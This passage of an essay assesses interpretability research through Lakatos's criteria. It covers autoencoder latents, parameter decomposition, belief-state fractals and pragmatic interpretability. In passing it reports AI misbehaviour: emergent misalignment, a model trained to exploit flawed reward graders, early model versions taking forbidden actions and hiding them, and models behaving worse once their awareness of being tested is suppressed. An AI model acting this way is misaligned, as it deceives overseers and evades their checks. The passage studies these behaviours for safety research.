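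Nobody had deduced the jump in in-context learning from the theory, but the proposed mechanism had testable consequences. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, so single-layer models should not show the jump, and they didn't. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a single layer could implement the mechanism. The jump appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones. These were predictions in Lakatos's sense, though they tested an account of one circuit, not the programme's hard core.

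The evidence was weaker for large models, where it mostly showed that two things happened at the same time. Later work also suggests that other attention heads contribute more when a large model learns a task from a few examples. None of this involved sparse autoencoders, so it supports the study of circuits in general.

The discovery of planning in rhymes depended on newer tools. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". They expected the model to improvise the second line and choose a rhyme only at the end. Instead, latents for "rabbit" were active before it had written the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted a latent for "green", it wrote a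 line that led up to "green".

The result contradicted the researchers' expectation, so they are unlikely to have read it into the graph. However, that expectation did not come from the programme's theory, which allows a network made of features and circuits either to plan or to improvise. A rival explanation is that information useful for the current word sometimes happens to be useful later. That seems unlikely here, because "rabbit" is little help in choosing the first word of the line.

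OpenAI's "persona" latents explain a phenomenon that other researchers had found by testing behaviour. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after such training. They reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that one latent, associated with morally dubious characters, had become more active. Adding its direction to a normal model made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced the misalignment.

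The autoencoder was useful because the researchers did not have to guess what to look for. But another group found a similar direction in smaller models by subtracting the average activations of a normal model from those of a misaligned one. Removing that direction also reduced the misalignment. The finding therefore supports the linear representation hypothesis more than it supports sparse dictionaries.

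The workspace-like "J-space" that Gurnee and colleagues reported in July 2026 is also a discovery, because the claims about features, directions and superposition don't imply that a network should have a workspace. In cognitive science, a workspace is a shared store that many specialised processes can read from and write to. A transformer's residual stream is already a shared store in a weak sense, so evidence for a workspace has to show something more selective.

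### Forecasts and a blind test

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would achieve. He gave probabilities of 99%, 95% and 80% to three kinds of demonstration, such as finding latents that look meaningful and editing a model with them. He gave between 5% and 25% to each of the other seven, which were mostly practical achievements, such as outperforming a standard fine-tuning method or repairing a harmful behaviour.

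The paper on Claude 3 Sonnet appeared about two weeks later. Casper judged that it had achieved the first three and none of the other seven. If he had given an achievement probability p, he added 1 − p points when the paper achieved it and subtracted p points when it did not. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points and the seven misses subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. He counted three achievements, while his probabilities implied 3.74 on average.

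Casper judged his own forecasts, and a single paper need not attempt everything that a method can do. His predictions were about researchers' results, not neural networks, so they cannot confirm or refute the linear representation hypothesis. But he put them on record before the paper came out, and later comparisons with simpler methods supported his doubts about practical use.

A better test of usefulness is to give researchers a problem whose answer someone else already knows. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the systems that grade its answers, even where the grading was flawed. One flaw was that recipes scored higher if they included chocolate. Four teams who did not know about this training had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, and three of them succeeded.

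Sparse autoencoders helped, as did tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data, but the game does not show how much the autoencoders contributed. The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only send it questions. Since the training data included documents about the scoring mistakes, access to the data may have mattered more than access to the weights.

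Companies have since used such tools on models they intend to release. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its safety assessment, describes cases in which early versions took forbidden actions and covered them up while latents associated with concealment were active. This is useful evidence when a model's own account is ambiguous, but it is harder to assess than evidence from the auditing game because nobody has an independent record of what the model was representing. A latent labelled "concealment" might respond to the topic of concealment without indicating an intention to conceal.

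| Claim | Stated before or after? | Confirmed? | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss is inversely proportional to width | After scaling laws were known, but not fitted to them | Roughly, with exponents of about 0.9 | Averaging of independent errors; effects of depth |
| Superposition makes networks easier to fool | Before (2022) | Yes in toy models, indirectly in image classifiers | Predictive patterns that people cannot see |
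| Training against attacks always reduces superposition | Before | Mixed results | Flaws in either measure of superposition |
| Mixture-of-experts models have less superposition | Before (2022) | Cleaner neurons, but no direct test | Sparse wiring |
| Induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning | After, though the tests of the mechanism were predictions | Yes in small models, less clearly in large ones | Other attention heads |
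| A model plans its rhymes | After, and against expectation | Yes, by interventions | Information that is useful later by accident |
| A persona latent controls emergent misalignment | After | Yes, by interventions | A general direction that needs no autoencoder to find |
| Models contain a workspace-like J-space | After | Too recent to judge | Ordinary sharing through the residual stream |
| Anthropic's 2024 paper would offer demonstrations but few practical gains | Before | Yes, by Casper's own scoring | The limited aims of one paper |
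| Interpretability helps to uncover a hidden objective | Before, as a hope | In part | Access to the training data |

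## Do rival approaches share the hard core, and do they predict more?

Lakatos thought researchers have an objective reason to leave a troubled programme only once a rival explains and predicts more. Interpretability researchers now have several alternatives to dictionaries of latents, which differ in how much they keep the assumptions of decomposability, linearity and superposition. As before, this report reaches its verdicts by applying Lakatos's criteria and does not take them from the sources.

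### Taking the weights apart

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn to reproduce activations. Parameter decomposition splits up the network's weights instead. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed looking for components that meet three conditions:

- Together they add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
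- Each is as simple as possible.

The toy network for "bank" shows how the conditions work together. Its first layer has four weights, with one row for each neuron and one column each for rivers and money. They split into two components:

```
( 2  1 )     ( 2  0 )     ( 0  1 )
( 1  2 )  =  ( 1  0 )  +  ( 0  2 )
```

One component reads the river input and writes (2, 1), and the other reads the money input and writes (1, 2). For a text that mentions only a river, one can delete the money component without changing anything. Splitting the weights by row, with one component per neuron, also gives two simple components that add up to the original weights. But processing a text about only a river then requires both, so the method ranks the split by topic higher.

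Braun and colleagues tried this on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons. The method recovered the mechanisms with only small errors. When Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced it in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, they acknowledged that it required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for anything much larger.

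Parameter decomposition depends on the decomposability thesis at least as much as autoencoders do. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, since otherwise nobody could separate them. The approach allows superposition, because a weight matrix may have more components than rows or columns, but does not require it. It does give up the idea that features are the fundamental units. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey gives that role to mechanisms and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a mechanism. A mechanism can work on several dimensions at once, so multidimensional representations, such as those of the days of the week, need no special treatment.

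### A prediction about splitting

In his June 2025 post, Sharkey also predicted that parameter decomposition could probably avoid splitting and absorption, because requiring the components to add up to the original weights limits how simple and how rarely active they can be. He stressed that this was only "in theory".

His reason turned out to be insufficient. Someone could replace the river component, R, with three components: a copy of R for texts about the Thames, another copy for texts about the Nile, and a leftover component, −R. The three add up to R, each is as simple as R, and a text about the Thames needs only one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme version with a separate component for every input, which amounts to a lookup table and explains nothing.

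Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), prevents this with a further condition. Switching the components that an input supposedly does not need on or off, fully or partly and in any combination, must not change the model's output. In the example, the split fails because switching on the Nile component for a text about the Thames raises the "water" score from 3 to 6, and switching on the leftover instead reduces it to 0. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so during training VPD samples some at random and searches for others that change the output most.

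Bushnaq and colleagues tested the prediction on a small language model. They ran VPD with room for 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as many components as in their main experiment. The number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of latents used by transcoders grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

This is a success on the first three of the four questions. A known failure prompted the change, an earlier document names it, and the new method predicts something the old one did not. The fourth is harder to answer. The researchers imposed the extra condition partly to prevent splitting, so the result resembles the Matryoshka design's success against absorption. But nobody chose the level at which the number of components would stop growing, so that level may reflect the network, the penalties used in training, or both. It also depends on what counts as "in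 use", since a different criterion gave 9,972 components in the main experiment. If other groups found the same components with different penalties, that would be better evidence that they belong to the network.

### How well does it work in language models?

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On average, VPD marked 205 components as necessary for each token, about 2% of those in use. The decomposed model's loss was 2.72 with all components switched on and 2.94 with only those marked necessary. The original model's loss was 2.71, and it had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

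The extra condition held only in part. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unnecessary components, the two models' predictions differed by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps the figure was 40.2, so some combination of "unnecessary" components ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue against demanding complete robustness, because a thorough search can exploit harmless noise. But they admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and without a threshold the condition cannot clearly fail.

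Their best results concern attention, which attribution graphs hold fixed. Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model, a single pair of components produces much of that behaviour across several heads. When the researchers removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had attended strongly to them. Earlier methods that treat each head as a unit would have missed this shared pair.

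The comparison with transcoders is less clear. VPD needed fewer active parts for the same accuracy when each method used its usual training objective, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the objectives. They also edited one component by hand to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the researchers say they deliberately chose an easy case.

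A competing method gives some reason to doubt that VPD will work in larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that weights alone cannot show which one the network uses, so their method ties each component to a feature in the activations. They compared it with VPD on one weight matrix from each of three models. They showed a language model four texts on which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out.

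| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | VPD | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

VPD did no better than chance on the two larger models. However, its competitors ran this test, and VPD's developers, who had trained it on a whole network at once, might have found better settings. Still, no result yet shows that VPD works on models with billions of parameters.

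### "Almost just a sparse autoencoder"

One could object that parameter decomposition only moves the old idea from activations to weights. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, an interview on an AI safety research podcast, Filan told Sharkey that the method struck him as "almost just a sparse autoencoder for the network". Sharkey agreed that the methods have many parallels, since both look for a short description that uses few objects at a time. But he said that weights are closer to the computation itself, whereas activations are its results.

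Sharkey is right that a transcoder is a separate network that may reach the right output in a different way from the original model, while VPD's components stay within the original architecture. But Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder can itself count as a parameter decomposition, because each latent reads one direction and writes another, as a simple weight component does. On the Qwen model, a transcoder interpreted this way did about as well as their own method.

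The objection matters most for the thick thesis, that a network has only one correct set of parts. Weights are a better place to look for such a set because they do not change from text to text. In the interview, though, Sharkey had not decided whether a network has a true decomposition. Even for a toy network he had designed himself, he was inclined to say that his description was merely shorter and simpler than the alternatives. Parameter decomposition therefore changes the protective belt but not the thin thesis.

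### A fractal calculated in advance

A bolder prediction came from computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer must remember about a process's past to predict its future. Suppose a hidden machine is in state A or state B and prints a 0 or a 1 at each step. The chance of a 0 is 80% in state A and 20% in state B. After each symbol, the machine has a 90% chance of staying in the same state. An observer who starts undecided and sees a 0 should raise the probability of state A from 50% to 80%, then lower it to 74% because the machine may have switched. After the same two steps, a second 0 would raise it to about 84%, while a 1 would lower it to about 43%.

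These probabilities are the observer's belief state. For a machine with three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences of symbols can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on such sequences would represent these belief states. They calculated the fractal for a three-state process, then found that a two-dimensional slice of a trained transformer's residual stream closely resembled it. The closer the match, the better the transformer predicted the next symbol.

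This is probably the clearest novel fact that any of these approaches has produced. The researchers calculated the predicted pattern using only the process that generated the data, and thinking of activations as sums of a few separate features gave no reason to expect a fractal. They had some freedom in choosing the slice that best fitted the predicted points, but a single slice has to fit every sequence at once, so it could not easily produce the pattern by luck.

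A year later, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reported an anomaly in transformers trained on the same process. The fractal in the final output matched the theory, but the one between the attention layer and the MLP looked markedly different. The paper's explanation is that attention cannot update a belief one symbol at a time. Instead, it adds up vectors for the past symbols, with less weight on distant ones, and this sum produces the unexpected shape. Researchers made this repair to the theory after finding the anomaly, but it follows from how attention works and should allow them to calculate the intermediate shape for other processes before they look.

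Computational mechanics keeps the assumption of linearity, since belief states appear in a flat subspace of activation space. It does not need superposition, because two dimensions are enough to represent beliefs over three hidden states. It also explains why representations have the shapes they do, which sparse dictionaries do not explain.

The theory is hardest to test on large language models, where interpretability researchers would most like to use it. Shai and colleagues knew the process that generated their data, but nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so nobody can work out the expected shape before examining the model. Games are an intermediate case. In Othello, the list of moves determines the board, so researchers can calculate what an ideal observer would believe, and Othello-GPT did represent the board linearly.

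### Simpler networks and descriptions in words

Another response to tangled networks is to train untangled ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits they found for simple tasks were small enough to follow by hand. The restriction made the models less capable for their size, and the researchers had difficulty making them much larger while keeping them interpretable.

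The change was part of the field's plan, which had included training cleaner networks since 2020. Anthropic's failed attempt restricted activations, whereas OpenAI restricted connections. However, the result is weak evidence for the hard core, because it shows only that networks can be trained to have understandable parts. Ordinary networks may still have none. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could use circuits found in a sparse model to correctly predict what happens inside an ordinary one.

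Other researchers have dropped the search for parts. They train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Barez and colleagues discuss one such method, LatentQA, and another group introduced "activation oracles" in 2025. A researcher might ask such a system whether the other model believes someone is testing it. The method needs no dictionary of features and doesn't assume that features are directions.

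It is harder to establish whether the answers are true. One recent system's developers warn that it is a black box and may describe structure that the activations do not contain. Like the flexible functions in Sutter and colleagues' proof, the system may also do the reasoning itself, for example by inferring a boat from activations that represent only a river. Researchers therefore have to check each answer by other means, such as an intervention, as they do with the labels of latents.

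| Approach | Decomposability | Linearity | Superposition | Most distinctive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition | Kept, with mechanisms as the parts | Weights add up, but features need not be single directions | Allowed | The number of components stops growing |
| Computational mechanics | Not needed | Kept | Not needed | A fractal calculated in advance |
| Weight-sparse training | Built in by training | Not needed | Discouraged | Small circuits in specially trained models |
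| Descriptions in words | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Readable answers that need checking |

None of these has superseded the work on features and circuits in Lakatos's sense. Computational mechanics made the most impressive prediction, but it does not yet explain planned rhymes or curve detectors. Systems that describe activations in words may prove more useful than any dictionary, but they do not explain how a network computes anything, so they compete with the programme's tools more than with its theory.

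### Does the pragmatic turn abandon the hard core?

In 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had already moved away from sparse autoencoders, argued that interpretability should be judged by progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task has a measurable result and stands in for the real goal of making AI safe. The team said researchers should choose such a task and use the simplest method that works. Its main example was again a model that recognises when it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition.

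The team also argued from its own history. It had studied autoencoders hoping to find an understandable description of any activation, and had measured progress by the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Looking back, the team felt it had learned little about its original question in the first six months. It learned more from trying autoencoders on tasks. For example, it had expected probes built from a few latents to cope better with unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not.

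Lakatos could have accepted that as a proper test, because the expectation followed from a theory about what latents are and could have turned out wrong. A proxy task is this kind of test only if researchers derive the expected result from a claim about how networks work before running the experiment. If they instead try five methods on a task and keep the best one, they learn which method to use but may learn nothing about networks.

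A critic of the pragmatic approach argued in 2026 that it will displace research aimed at understanding models. Researchers who look inside models have to do extra work, but they would compete on the same metric as people who only adjust a model's inputs and outputs. Projects would survive if they improved the metric, whether or not anyone learned anything from them. The critic's example was systems that describe activations in words, which may help with monitoring without explaining what a model computes.

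Others had objected earlier that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Defenders replied that most progress comes from modest steps. The dispute is partly about time, because a team that expects very powerful AI within a few years has less reason to wait for a theory, even one it thinks would eventually succeed.

Nanda's team has suspended the decomposability thesis, though it still relies on directions whenever it steers a model. It has not abandoned the thesis, since it says that it cannot rule out success for more ambitious work and does not want such work to stop. But it does not protect the thesis either, because its projects would make sense even if networks had no understandable parts. The team answers the exit test fairly clearly by saying that its proposal is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that the name doesn't matter.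 Barez and colleagues, however, still list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations within the field.

The larger change is in the aim, because an improvement on a safety task is a novel fact in Lakatos's sense only if a theory implied it. Pragmatic interpretability also has no theory of neural networks that could explain more than the old one. Researchers can therefore leave the programme for it, and may be right to, but they would not have what Lakatos considered a reason to think the programme is mistaken.
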